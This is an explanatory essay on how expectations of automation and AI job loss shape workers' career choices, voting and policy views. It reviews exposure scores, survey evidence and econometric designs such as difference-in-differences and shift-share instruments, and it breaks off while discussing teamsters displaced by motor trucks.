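# Natural experiments on how automation expectations change behavior and political attitudes

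## Telling automation exposure, expectation and job loss apart

An automation expectation, which many studies call perceived automation risk, is a person's belief about how likely machines are to take or worsen their job, or jobs in general. Economists and political scientists study these beliefs because people can act on them while the jobs still exist. A student might avoid accounting, a voter might change party, or a citizen might want the technology restricted. To find out whether the belief causes the behavior, researchers look for natural experiments, which are events outside people's control that affect some people more than others. They have used plant closures, price shocks, new regulation, changes in trade and the release of a new technology.

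Automation exposure, expectation and job loss are hard to tell apart, as the example of an administrative employee in Germany in the spring of 2022 shows. *Automatability of Occupations, Workers’ Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (2023) by Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner covers this occupation. The occupation has an automatability score of 100 percent, because experts at the research institute of the Federal Employment Agency judged that computers or computer-controlled machines could already do all of its core tasks. The worker has probably never seen the score, but may come to expect the job to disappear after trying some new software or reading about it. Later the employer cuts the job or keeps it. At some point the worker responds, for example by signing up for a course, joining a union or voting for another party.

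Exposure is a score for how far a given technology could do the tasks of a job, a field of study or a region. An automation expectation is a worker's belief about how automation will affect their work. Realised loss means jobs, hours or earnings that have already gone. Workers can act on either the expectation or the loss. If someone retrains but then keeps the old job for another twenty years, they have responded to a belief alone, which economists call an anticipation effect. Someone who turns against the government after a layoff has responded to a loss, whatever they believed beforehand.

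### What an exposure score measures

The German score is the share of an occupation's core tasks that a machine could do entirely by itself. If experts mark eight of an occupation's ten core tasks as fully automatable, the score is 80 percent, assuming workers spend equal time on each task.

The most widely used exposure score for large language models, the technology behind chatbots, comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou and colleagues, 2023) and follows a looser rule. A task counts as exposed if access to a language-model tool would cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, *AI Exposure Scores*, 2026). Human and machine judges apply that test to task descriptions from a US government database, and the results are added up by occupation. On this measure, about 80 percent of American workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and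 19 percent have at least half.

Halving the time a task takes doesn't necessarily eliminate the job. A translator who works twice as fast may earn more, or may find that clients need half as many translators, and the exposure score is the same in both cases. *Who is Afraid of AI?* (2026), a policy brief from the Kiel Institute for the World Economy that Aili Tang co-wrote, lists translators, software developers and data analysts among the most exposed occupations, and construction labourers and nursing aides among the least. According to the ILO's *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the UN's labour agency, earlier measures of computerization pointed to lower-paid workers in routine jobs, while newer ones point to analytical, administrative and managerial work.

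The scores are also inconsistent with one another. Lund and colleagues cite a replication by Yin and colleagues, which applied the 2023 rubric using three newer AI models as judges and got average exposure figures that differed by a factor of 3.6. They also cite Frank and colleagues, who compared a decade of scores and found them weakly correlated, in some cases negatively. A claim that a job is "exposed" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which score the researcher used.

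### How far beliefs follow the scores

Lergetporer and colleagues asked 3,012 employed Germans what percentage of the core tasks in their occupation machines could do, and compared the answers with the experts' scores. The correlation was 0.2, so the scores account for about 4 percent of the variation in beliefs. In occupations with high scores, the median guess was 30 percent and the median score was 75. In occupations with low scores, the median guess was 20 percent and the median score was 25. Workers' guesses therefore differed much less between the two groups than the scores did. The researchers describe this as underestimation, which is accurate for two thirds of respondents if the scores are right. But the experts rated whole occupations on the technology of 2019, and workers know things about their own jobs that an occupational average doesn't capture.

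That survey took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and it asked about tasks rather than job loss. In *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations*, Green, Grant and colleagues (2025) asked a representative sample in Great Britain whether they expected to gain or lose from AI in their occupation. About 24 percent of workers expected to lose and 10 percent expected to gain, while about two thirds expected neither. Their answers correlated with expert exposure scores but also varied with education, gender, age and sector of employment, and the researchers conclude that occupational scores cannot account for who feels like a winner or a loser. Workers who expected to gain and those who expected to lose supported redistribution to a similar degree, but they differed on immigration and on spending on education and training.

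In the United States, too, automation exposure is only loosely related to expected job loss. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,000 US workers in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. On average, workers saw a 20 percent chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. The average was 21 percent in more exposed occupations and 16 percent in less exposed ones, a small gap given how much the jobs differ in measured exposure. The gap was somewhat larger between workers who used AI at work, who gave an average of 25 percent, and those who did not, who gave 18 percent. Among users, each additional ten hours of use a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 points higher, even within the same broad occupation. Hartley and colleagues think workers learn what AI can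 do by using it, but workers who fear losing their jobs may also use it more.

The 20 percent figure needs some caution. In a 2024 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, American workers put their chance of losing a job for any reason over the next twelve months at 13 percent, which would come to about 24 percent over two years. Either AI now accounts for most of Americans' fear of losing their jobs, or people give higher estimates when a question names a threat. The second explanation seems at least as likely, and it is a reason to trust comparisons between groups more than the 20 percent figure itself.

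Across broad groups of workers, fear of automation seems to have shifted along with what the technology can do. Golin and Rauh's *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, published in December 2022, found that less educated American workers were more afraid than others, and that people in food preparation put their chance of displacement within ten years at nearly one half. By April 2026, the pattern in Britain was the opposite: 45 percent of graduate workers worried that AI would replace them, compared with 34 percent of non-graduates, according to *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) by the Policy Institute at King's College London. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026), a survey of 8,234 people in the UK, the US, Denmark and India, found that 40 percent of white-collar workers and 29 percent of manual and service workers thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would replace their job within ten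 years. The surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, so the size of the shift is uncertain, but its direction matches the change in exposure scores. Exposure scores can therefore be a fair guide to which occupations have worried workers, even when they poorly predict which individuals worry.

Lall (2026) reports in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* that highly exposed workers in Western Europe tend to expect better pay and prospects because they think AI will make them more productive. More exposed workers there are also less likely to support redistribution, the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. Exposure is therefore a misleading proxy for fear among these voters. According to the University of Exeter's *Consistent social divides across Europe about perceptions of AI and job security*, about a third of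 Europeans see generative AI as an opportunity for their job, a third as a threat and a third as both.

*How does AI automation impact workers’ political behaviour?* conflicts with Lall's result. It uses European Social Survey data from 26 countries, scores exposure by matching patents to occupational tasks, and finds that exposed workers support radical-right parties more. The two studies use different exposure scores and cover different countries. Timing may also matter, since the European Social Survey interviews ran from 2016 to 2022, before ChatGPT, when few office workers can have had a chatbot in mind. Neither result alone is evidence about what people expected.

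### Fear has run ahead of measured loss

Hartley and colleagues also looked for actual job losses. They used difference-in-differences, comparing how job postings and layoffs changed after ChatGPT's release in more and less exposed American occupations. For every ten percentage points of additional predicted AI use, postings fell by 2.7 percent relative to other occupations, and the monthly rate of workers moving from a job into unemployment rose by 0.14 percentage points. Both changes are within the margin of error.

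As Hartley and colleagues say, their estimates rule out anything close to mass displacement, but they do not rule out substantial harm. The upper end of the range for layoffs is an increase of 0.37 percentage points a month, a third of the base rate of about 1.1 percent. One alternative exposure score, which Anthropic built largely from observed AI use, gives a statistically significant 11 percent fall in job postings. Hartley and colleagues distrust this score because firms already in trouble may be more likely to push staff to use AI. The postings data end in February 2025 and the layoff data in November 2025, so the findings cover only the first two or three years.

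A cruder measure comes from Britain, where 4 percent of workers say they have already lost a job because of AI, according to a report by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, covered in Eastern Eye's *One in 25 UK workers say AI cost them job*. Even this figure partly reflects belief, since dismissed workers seldom know for certain whether the cause was software, a weak market or a manager. Far more British workers, 38 percent, told the Policy Institute at King's College London that they worried about AI replacing them. Studies of Britain or the US in these years are mostly about people who fear losing a job to AI but have not lost one.

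### Worry about oneself and worry about society

People also worry about society or the economy as a whole, which political scientists call sociotropic concern, as distinct from concern about their own position. In the King's College survey, 69 percent of workers worried about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI, and 38 percent worried about their own job. At least 31 percent of workers therefore worried about the economy but not about their own job.

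The two worries can move in opposite directions. Jacobs built one index of personal threat and another of societal threat, and found that British and American workers thought AI worse for society than for themselves, while workers in Denmark and India thought the reverse. Indians who used AI at work felt their own jobs to be at more risk and society to be at less. (The personal index includes questions about the respondent's whole industry, so it is not purely personal.)

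In vote-choice data from 15 European countries, people who feel personally threatened by automation are more likely to vote for the left and less likely to vote for the populist right, while people who worry about the collective risk are more likely to vote for the populist right. One possible explanation is that personal threat makes people want income protection, while collective threat makes them anxious about status and a disappearing way of life. A survey that includes only a general question about whether automation is "a threat" would pool the two groups, so their opposite effects on support for the populist right could cancel out.

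### What counts as a response, and what counts as backlash

Researchers have looked for the effects of automation expectations mainly in skill investment, in voting and in support for AI restrictions.

Skill investment covers choices of degree, training and occupation. Workplace Journal's *Majority of UK workers fear AI will cut jobs, KCL study finds* (2026) reports a King's College finding that 30 percent of British university students say they would choose a different undergraduate degree because of AI. This hypothetical choice is much weaker evidence than an enrolment record. Among parents of children aged 11 to 29, 29 percent say they have acted on their expectations by encouraging a career that AI is less likely to replace or affect.

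Voting includes the decision whether to vote. An AI restriction is a policy that slows, taxes, limits or bans the building or use of AI, as distinct from one that compensates or retrains the people AI displaces. A policy can do both. Compare the Cloud's *UK public fears AI will mostly benefit investors and large companies* reports that 53 percent in the King's College survey back government-guaranteed retraining, and the same share back a tax on companies that replace workers with AI, with the money going to retraining. Two thirds favor close regulation of AI firms even if it slows development. Elena Simperl, who directs the university's AI institute, nonetheless reads the survey as showing a public that "isn't asking us to slow down on AI".

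Automation exposure, expectations and job loss are distinct from backlash, which is organised or electoral action against a technology or its promoters. Negative survey answers do not qualify. To count as backlash against AI, there must be an observable action, such as a strike, protest, machine-breaking, campaign donation or vote, and it must target AI or its promoters. A ballot measure against data centers meets both conditions. A swing to the radical right in a town with many clerks exposed to automation meets only the first, unless the party campaigned against AI, because immigration or prices may have motivated those voters.

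Whether people act on a hostile opinion depends on salience, the weight an issue carries when they decide how to vote or act. A voter can intensely dislike AI and still choose a candidate based on housing costs. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that politicizing AI reduces its potential to mobilize people.

### Why fearful people may vote differently for other reasons

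If a survey finds that workers who fear automation vote more often for a certain party, that doesn't show the fear changed their votes, because something else could explain both. Golin and Rauh point out that some workers are less adaptable than others. These workers fear automation because they find new tools hard to learn, and they want a larger welfare state because any change in the labor market would hurt them. Low adaptability could therefore produce both attitudes even if neither causes the other.

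Frightened workers can be more likely than calm ones to vote for a party even if fear changes nobody's vote. In a hypothetical survey of 200 workers, 100 adapt poorly, and 60 of them are afraid. The other 100 adapt well, and 20 of them are afraid. Whether or not they are afraid, 60 percent of those who adapt poorly and 20 percent of those who adapt well vote for the party. The party then gets 40 votes from the 80 frightened workers (50 percent) and 40 from the 120 calm ones (33 percent), a gap of 17 points.

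Political views can also cause fear of AI, as when supporters of a party that warns about AI come to share its concern. General pessimism may cause both the fear and the political views. Jacobs raises this possibility about the link between perceived AI threat and the income people would accept to stop working. A frightened worker may also have already lost hours or seen colleagues lose their jobs, in which case the worker is voting in response to a loss that has already happened. Statistical controls help only with traits that researchers have measured, and surveys rarely measure adaptability.

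One remedy is to change only the belief. Golin and Rauh told a randomly chosen half of 4,284 American workers how likely people in their occupation thought it was that automation would cost them their job, and told the other half nothing. In the uninformed half, workers with no fear of losing their job favored an average income tax rate below 15 percent, while those certain of losing it favored about a third. Learning of a risk 50 to 100 percentage points above their own estimate raised workers' preferred rate by only 4 points. The comparison is rough because people only partly adjust their beliefs toward a number they are given, but it suggests that much of the original gap had other causes. The contrast is sharper for retraining, where fearful workers were more likely to say they planned to retrain but the information had no significant effect on those plans.

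Lergetporer and colleagues ran a similar experiment but found a different effect on training. Germans in highly automatable occupations who learned their occupation's automatability score rated their chance of taking further training 4.6 percentage points higher than the uninformed group's 37.6 percent. The results may differ because the experiments took place in different countries, or because this one gave workers an expert count of automatable tasks while the other told them about other workers' fears.

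Both experiments recorded what people said minutes after reading a sentence on a screen, not whether they later enrolled or voted. To study those actions, researchers need a real-world event that alarms some workers more than others, for reasons unrelated to how adaptable or pessimistic they already were, and that has not yet caused any of them to lose a job.

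## Choosing a shock that moves expectations

In most natural experiments on automation, the effects of beliefs are hard to separate from the effects of income, because most shocks change both. When a car plant closes, for example, its workers lose their wages and people elsewhere in town start to worry about their own jobs. If the town then votes differently, a researcher who has only the election result can't tell whether the lost wages or the worry caused the change.

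If an event changes beliefs a year before it changes incomes, researchers have a year to observe people who are worried but no poorer. Whether beliefs or incomes usually change first depends on the kind of shock.

| Shock | What usually changes, in order | What a study of it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Plant closure | Beliefs, when the employer gives notice; then jobs and earnings; then population, as people leave | Mainly the effect of loss, and the effect of expectation if the notice period is long |
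| Price shock, such as a fall in the oil price | Income and beliefs at nearly the same time; then population | The effect of a change in income, which may have nothing to do with machines |
| Trade change, such as a tariff cut or a surge of imports | Beliefs, if the change is public beforehand; jobs and earnings over several years; population slowly | The combined effect of loss and fear, with foreign countries as an obvious target for blame |
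| Regulation, such as a date for closing coal mines | Beliefs, on the announcement; income when the rule starts, or earlier if firms stop investing; then population | The effect of expectation, between the announcement and the start |
| Technology release | Beliefs, among people who hear about it; income years later, if at all; population hardly | The effect of expectation, if beliefs changed enough to measure |

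Regulations with a known start date and technology releases are the best candidates for studying expectations, but both have drawbacks. People who expect to lose their jobs because of a regulation can blame the government that passed it. It is harder to blame a government for a new machine, so votes cast in response to a regulation may be a poor guide to how people respond to automation. With a new technology, it is often unclear when workers began to worry. Teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons, lost most of their work to motor trucks only after the trucks had been on the road for years.

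Plant closures have a precise date and a list of affected people, but firms seldom close healthy plants, so workers may have expected the closure long before the official notice. Price shocks are sudden, but workers in an oil town have lived through slumps before and may expect their wages to recover.

Researchers also need to check what a shock did to incomes, because the same kind of shock can have different effects in different places and periods. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that the industrial robots added in the United States between 1990 and 2007, about one per thousand workers, lowered the share of people in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 percent in the average local labor market, compared with one that had no exposure to robots. In Germany, however, *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) found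 that new service jobs fully offset the manufacturing jobs that robots displaced between 1994 and 2014. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (Altindag, El Cheikh Taha and colleagues, 2026) studied the United States from 2004 to 2016 and found no fall in employment in the areas with more robots, with a negative effect early in the period and a positive one later. A political study that uses robots as a measure of economic loss could therefore assume a loss that did not happen.

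### Splitting the effect between expectation and loss

A simple equation helps to keep the possible causes apart:

change in outcome = b1 × change in expectation + b2 × realised loss + other channels

If the outcome is a party's vote share, the coefficient b1 is the number of points the party gains when people's expected risk of losing their job rises by one point and their income stays the same. The coefficient b2 is the number of points it gains for each percent of earnings people lose while their expected risk stays the same. The other channels are everything else the shock changes, such as the price of goods or who lives in the area.

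One shock gives one equation with two unknowns, which has no unique solution. Two shocks can be enough. In a hypothetical case, shock A raises expected risk by 10 points, cuts earnings by 5 percent and moves the vote by 3 points. Shock B also cuts earnings by 5 percent, but it raises expected risk by only 2 points and moves the vote by 1.4 points. If there are no other channels:

- Shock A: 10 × b1 + 5 × b2 = 3
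- Shock B: 2 × b1 + 5 × b2 = 1.4

Subtracting one line from the other removes the earnings term and leaves 8 × b1 = 1.6, so b1 is 0.2. Substituting that into either line gives a b2 of 0.2. Expectation accounts for 2 of the 3 points in shock A, but only 0.4 of the 1.4 points in shock B.

This solution depends on several conditions. Both coefficients must be the same for both shocks, which is doubtful if shock A hit young clerks and shock B hit miners close to retirement. The losses must be distributed similarly, since a 5 percent pay cut for everyone and the loss of every twentieth job lower total earnings by the same amount but may have different political effects. The effects of fear and loss must also be additive, so that fear doesn't have a larger effect on people who have already lost money. Other channels must be absent or of known size. Finally, the shocks must differ in their mix of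 fear and loss. If shock B were half of shock A in every respect, its equation would add no information.

Small mistakes can change the estimates a lot. Suppose a party campaigned hard on shock A and gained one of its three points from the campaign. Fear and loss then explain only 2 points, b1 falls from 0.2 to 0.075, and b2 rises to 0.25. Or suppose the survey missed most of the rise in expected risk after shock B, which was really 6 points. Then b1 is 0.4 and b2 is minus 0.2, so the same votes would imply that losing income drives people away from the party.

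Dippel, Gold and colleagues (2017), in *Instrumental Variables and Causal Mechanisms*, attempted a related split with a single kind of shock, the growth of German trade with low-wage countries between 1987 and 2009. Imports raised the vote for the extreme right, and the researchers estimated that 70 to 128 percent of the increase came through the local labor market (employment, unemployment and wages). The share can exceed 100 percent because other effects of imports, such as cheaper goods, may have moved votes the opposite way. With only one shock, they had to assume that hidden factors affecting both imports and votes do so mainly through the labor market. For example, a local slump may reduce both imports and jobs, but it should change votes only because people lose work. The estimate varies from 70 to 128 percent when they relax this assumption.

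Fear of the future may still have mattered a good deal in Germany. Dippel and colleagues list such anxiety among the effects outside the labor market, where cheaper goods and government aid could offset it. The labor-market share probably also includes some of this anxiety, because people worry more about their own jobs when they see their neighbors laid off. Separating labor-market effects from all other effects therefore doesn't separate the effects of loss from those of expectation.

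### Three ways to isolate expectation

One way to isolate the effect of expectations is to measure the outcome before the loss arrives. If a government announces in 2024 that it will close a mine in 2028, voters in 2026 can respond to the expected closure before it costs them any wages. But losses may start early. The mine may stop hiring, and house prices may fall as soon as the closure is announced, so researchers need data on local jobs, hours and prices for the whole period between the announcement and the closure.

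Expectations can also change income by themselves. Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, gives the example of unemployed people who learn that they will soon receive training. They leave unemployment more slowly, and in her model they earn less before the training begins because they search less hard for work. A worker who expects to lose a job might turn down overtime or leave early for a safer position at lower pay. The expectation then causes the drop in earnings, and a researcher who controls for earnings will remove part of the effect under study.

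Another way is to study people who have lost nothing yet, such as students or workers who still have their jobs. But students may have a parent who has lost work, and workers who keep their jobs through a shock are a selected group. Dauth and colleagues found that as robots spread, German manufacturing workers who stayed at their original plant moved into new tasks and earned more, while those who had to leave typically earned less. A sample of workers who kept their jobs would therefore include many who had gained. It is safer to define the group by something the shock can't change, such as age or occupation before the shock, and then check what happened to their incomes.

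Researchers can also compare two shocks that have different causes but produce equal losses. *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US* (Chugunova, Keller and Samila, 2023) compares robots with Chinese imports, which lowered household income by similar amounts, and finds that only robots reduced turnout. This is good evidence that something besides income matters, but it isn't necessarily expected job loss, because the cause of a layoff also affects whom people blame and whether they think a government could help. Equal average losses may also fall on different people. Chugunova and colleagues note that the effect of imports was more concentrated in manufacturing.

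### Difference-in-differences when people act early

Difference-in-differences compares changes over time in more and less affected groups. It assumes that the groups would have changed by the same amount without the shock (parallel trends) and that the affected group doesn't respond before the shock happens (no anticipation). Researchers who study expectations want to measure the early responses that violate the second assumption, though most economists treat them as a nuisance.

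Suppose an employer announces that its plants in certain towns will close. A party's support in those towns is 20 percent before the announcement, 24 percent a year later while the plants are still open, and 27 percent after they close. In comparison towns, support is 20, 21 and 22 percent at the same times. Relative to the comparison towns, support in the affected towns rises 3 points before the closures and another 2 points after them. A researcher who starts the comparison just before the closures will report an effect of 2 points, when the full effect of the announcement and the closures may be 5.

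In Fenaroli's notation, the true effect after the event equals the measured difference, plus the anticipation effect just before the event, minus any gap in trends that would have opened without it. With parallel trends, that is 2 + 3 − 0 = 5. But the plant towns may have been drifting toward the party by 3 points a year anyway, with no one reacting to the announcement. If that drift continued, the effect of the closures is 2 + 0 − 3 = −1. The same six percentages are consistent with both explanations, and Fenaroli stresses that data from before the event can't distinguish anticipation from trends that were never parallel.

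A longer record from before the announcement helps distinguish anticipation from a difference in trends that already existed. Anticipation is the likelier explanation if the two sets of towns moved together for ten years and diverged in the month of the announcement, but not if they had been drifting apart all along. Fenaroli calculates how far the assumptions of parallel trends and no anticipation would have to fail to overturn a result. She applies this to Medicare Part D, the US drug insurance program, which was announced two years before it started, so some people may have put off buying medicine. The conclusion that the program raised drug spending holds as long as the gap in trends after the start is no larger than the largest gap before it. Once she allows for people having waited, a smaller gap is enough to overturn that conclusion.

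The starting date matters for the same reason. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (2025) separates the decision to adopt a policy from its implementation. If the groups would have followed parallel trends without the decision, the usual difference-in-differences estimate mixes the effect of implementation with the effect of anticipating it. A study of expectations should therefore start comparing the groups before the decision, and report effects between the decision and implementation separately from later effects.

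### Surveys with an event in the middle

Sometimes an event happens while a survey is in the field. People interviewed the day after the event have had no time to gain or lose much income, so if their answers differ from those given the day before, the difference is more likely to come from a change in beliefs. Muñoz, Falcó-Gimeno and Hernández (2019), in *Unexpected Event during Survey Design*, set out the assumptions behind this event-during-survey design. The design is now common, and Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026), in *Analyzing the impact of events through surveys*, count more than 30 before-and-after studies in three leading political science journals since 2015.

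Bertoli and colleagues show that the error in such a comparison is the sum of four parts. The first is a difference in who answers, because survey firms may reach retired people first and busy workers later. *Nonrandom Timing, Biased Inference?*, a UCLA thesis, adds that interviewers often finish one area before moving to the next, so people interviewed before and after the event may also live in different places. The second is the effect of anything else that changed between the interviews, such as a different news story. The third is anticipation, when people react before the event, and the fourth is a change in how honestly people answer.

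The size of the anticipation error depends on what the researcher wants to know. Suppose a company announces the launch date of an AI system months ahead, and workers read about the system before it launches. Comparing the days just before and just after the launch gives a fair estimate of the effect of launching on schedule rather than postponing at the last minute. It gives a poor estimate of the effect of the system's existence, because people in the "before" group had already heard about it. News that spreads slowly causes the opposite problem. Awareness of ChatGPT spread over weeks, so many people interviewed just after its release had not yet heard of it.

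Interviewing the same people twice removes the difference in who answers, but people may repeat their earlier answer out of habit, which makes the event's effect look smaller than it was. Quotas for age or education can also reduce the error, but Bertoli and colleagues show that under some conditions they increase it. Neither method separates the event's effect from that of other news in the same week. Researchers can check whether answers also jump on questions that the event shouldn't affect.

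If the survey asks about both beliefs and votes, researchers can use the event to estimate b1. For example, if expected job risk is 4 points higher after the event and support for a party is 0.8 points higher, the estimate of b1 is 0.8 divided by 4, or 0.2. This treats the event as an instrument, meaning that it changes expected job risk and affects party support only through that change. The second requirement is hard to meet. The launch of an AI system might also make people angry at technology companies or hopeful about medicine, and some of the 0.8 points may come from those reactions. The estimate also applies to the days after the news, and people may have calmed down by the next election.

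### Shift-share measures

Most studies of robots and votes cover whole regions over a decade or more. Nobody has counted the robots in every region, so researchers estimate the change in their number with a shift-share measure. They multiply the national change in each industry's robots (the shift) by that industry's earlier share of local jobs (the share), then add up the results.

A region might have 20 percent of its jobs in car manufacturing and 2 percent in food processing. Nationally, the car industry adds 30 robots per thousand workers, the food industry adds 5, and other industries add none. The region's predicted exposure is 0.20 × 30 + 0.02 × 5 = 6.1 robots per thousand workers. Another region, with 5 percent of its jobs in cars and 10 percent in food, has a predicted exposure of 2.0. If a party gains 2.05 points more in the first region, dividing that by the 4.1 difference in exposure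 gives an estimate of half a point for each additional robot per thousand workers.

American firms may buy robots because their industry is already in trouble, and that trouble may itself change votes. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore replaced the American figures with robot adoption in European countries that were ahead of the United States. The European figures shouldn't reflect problems specific to American firms, so researchers can use them as an instrument, predicting American exposure from European adoption and relating the outcome only to the predicted part. The method still fails if something else, such as cheap imports, hit the same industries on both continents.

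Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2024) write in *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* that a shift-share estimate is credible only if either the shifts or the shares are close to random. The shifts would be random if a lottery decided how many robots each industry adopts. It then wouldn't matter that car regions differ from farming regions, because the car industry would have been as likely to draw a low number as a high one. This argument needs many industries, because with only two, the one that draws the high number may happen to be in places where politics was already changing.

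A study that relies on the shares instead must assume that, without robots, votes in regions with many car jobs would have moved in parallel with votes elsewhere. The number of industries no longer matters, but the car share has to capture the effect of robots alone. In practice, the same 20 percent also measures how much the region suffers from high fuel prices or foreign competition. Borusyak and colleagues call such shares "generic" and conclude that studies of robots and Chinese imports can't plausibly rely on them.

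Robot studies therefore need many independent shifts, but they have few. Altindag and colleagues, using the same method as Acemoglu and Restrepo, calculated that the car industry accounted for about 72 percent of the total weight in their estimate. The data cover 19 industries, but the weights are so uneven that the design effectively has only about two shifts. The imbalance is even greater in the invented car region above, where cars account for 6.0 of the 6.1 robots.

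Having so few shocks also makes it hard to judge an estimate's precision. Distant regions with similar industries tend to have similar surprises, so they aren't independent observations, and ordinary margins of error can be too narrow. Econometricians have developed corrections, but these also require many unrelated shocks. When Altindag and colleagues tried one, it produced much smaller margins of error than the ordinary method, which they took as a sign that it understated uncertainty. They kept the ordinary margins and described the problem as a limitation of the design.

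Several checks make it less likely that a slump in the car industry explains the findings. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the car industry did not drive their results, and that areas with high later exposure had no unusual trends in jobs or wages between 1970 and 1990. Altindag and colleagues allowed for changes in local car employment and for different trends in places with more car jobs. They also replaced robot exposure with the share of jobs made up of routine tasks, using a different instrument. The results pointed in the same direction. But the robot estimates still rest on two effective shocks rather than nineteen, so their direction deserves more confidence than their exact size.

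Shift-share estimates can also mislead when robots affect some places more than others. The estimate is then a weighted average of the local effects, and *Overidentification in Shift-Share Designs* (Hahn, Kuersteiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that some of the weights can be negative. For example, if the true effects in two places are 1 and 4, and their weights are 1.5 and −0.5, the estimate is −0.5 even though both effects are positive. Researchers can look for this problem by estimating the effect one industry at a time and checking whether the estimates are similar.

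A simpler problem is that regions with more manufacturing tend to have higher predicted exposure, and these regions may change politically for many other reasons. In the car region, for example, industries that use robots make up 22 percent of jobs. Borusyak and colleagues advise controlling for the total share of jobs in the industries that the measure covers. Adding this control to a well-known study of Chinese imports and American jobs reduced the estimated losses.

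Political scientists have been slow to run such checks. Park (2026), in *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science*, an unfinished manuscript that his advisers posted after his death, reviewed 35 articles and found that only a few discussed and tested their assumptions. He also re-analysed Colantone and Stanig's finding that Chinese imports made Western European voters more nationalist, using data he reconstructed for 2001 to 2007. On one measure, the estimate went from 0.65 (standard error 0.21) to 3.6 (standard error 11) after he controlled for differences between years and between each country's industries. An estimate that uncertain is compatible with no effect, the original effect or a much larger one. The controls left almost no variation for the instrument to explain, and Park did not present the result as a reversal of the original finding.

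### A checklist for judging a study

- Did beliefs measurably move? The study should include the same question about job risk before and after the shock, or in more and less affected places. An exposure score is no substitute, because workers' beliefs follow such scores only loosely. Without a measure of beliefs, a study may still show that a shock changed votes, but the role of expectation is a guess.

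- Had losses already begun? Look for data on hours, earnings and hiring, as well as layoffs. If these fell before the outcome changed, the study is about loss and expectation together.

- Were trends parallel beforehand? Several earlier periods are much better than one, and they should end before the news broke. A test that finds no significant difference in a small sample is weak evidence, because it could also miss a large one.

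- Did people move away? If a town has 1,000 voters and 300 support a party, its share is 30 percent. When 100 of the other voters leave to find work, the share rises to 33 percent although nobody has changed their mind. Chugunova and colleagues control for net migration, but following the same individuals is better where the data allow it.

- Do the results survive another exposure score? A finding that appears with only one score may reflect how its designers rated certain jobs. The second score should come from different data, as the routine-task measure did for Altindag and colleagues, since two scores built from the same task descriptions can share the same mistakes.

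## Estimating career choices made before jobs disappear

Teenagers choosing a trade, and adults who enter or leave one while employers are still hiring, have usually not yet lost anything to automation. Their choices are therefore some of the cleanest evidence that expecting automation changes behavior.

### Why a threatened trade has to pay more

In *Obsolescence Rents* (2024), Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues model an occupation that a new technology may wipe out at an unknown date. They use an overlapping-generations model, in which each person works for two periods, first as a young worker and then as an old one. In any period, the old workers of one generation work alongside the young workers of the next. People choose an occupation when young, and pay in the occupation falls as more people enter it. They also differ in how much they dislike the work. A young person enters if:

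(w1 − d) + δ × (expected w2 − d) > 0

Here w1 is pay now, w2 is pay in old age, and d is the lowest pay that would make up for the unpleasantness of the work. The weight on the future, δ, is between 0 and 1, and the person's best alternative is valued at zero.

Before anyone sees a threat, workers expect their later wage, w2, to equal their current wage, w1. Once the threat appears, they believe there is a probability λ in each period that demand for their work will drop for good. Expected future pay falls, so fewer young people enter at any given wage, and the shortage of workers pushes the wage up. Cavounidis and colleagues call this extra pay an obsolescence rent.

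The higher wage lasts until the technology arrives, then drops below its original level. At first it falls below its new long-run level too, because the occupation still has too many older workers who entered when prospects were better. Employment therefore falls both when the news comes and when the technology arrives, while the wage rises after the news and falls after the arrival.

A simplified yearly example shows roughly how large the rent might be. Suppose a worker faces a 5 percent chance each year that a machine will reduce their remaining lifetime earnings by $60,000. The expected loss is 0.05 × $60,000, or $3,000 a year. A worker who cares only about average earnings would therefore want about $3,000 a year more than an equally pleasant but safe job pays. At 5 percent a year, the machine arrives after 20 years on average, and 20 payments of $3,000 equal the $60,000 loss.

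The model follows the same logic. For someone who is only just willing to enter, the two sides of the inequality above are equal, and the equation rearranges to:

extra pay = λ × fall in pay × δ / (1 + δ)

As in the yearly example, the extra pay is the probability of the shock times the size of the loss. The last factor appears because workers in the model face the risk only once, between youth and old age, but spread the compensation over both periods.

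The yearly example simplifies by giving everyone the same $60,000 loss, although a 25-year-old has many more years of pay at stake than a 60-year-old. It also overstates the rise in the market wage, which would be less than $3,000 because the people who most dislike the work drop out first, and those who still enter would have accepted lower pay. If workers could switch occupations freely, nobody would get stuck and the rent would disappear. But most people dislike risk and would want more than $3,000 to take this gamble.

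To explain who stays and who leaves, Cavounidis and colleagues let some old workers in their model change jobs after seeing whether the technology has arrived. Old workers have no later period to worry about, so the rent is just a higher wage to them, while young workers must weigh that wage against the chance of being stuck in the occupation when it collapses. The threatened occupation's workforce therefore gets older. If enough old workers can move, the occupation ends up with more of them than before the threat.

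The age of newcomers is a better sign of what people expect of an occupation's future than the average age of its whole workforce. Shrinking occupations often age simply because young people stop joining, while older workers stay because their skills are worth less elsewhere. This doesn't explain why older people would join from other occupations.

### Tests on teamsters, computerised jobs and truckers

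The main historical test is on teamsters, the drivers of horse-drawn wagons. The United States had about 10,000 registered motor trucks in 1910, more than a million by 1920 and about 3.5 million by 1929. Cavounidis and colleagues judge from magazine and newspaper articles that the threat to teamsters became increasingly clear between 1910 and 1919 and that the shock came just after the First World War. They count 421,983 male teamsters in census records for 1910, 350,657 for 1920 and 177,815 for 1930.

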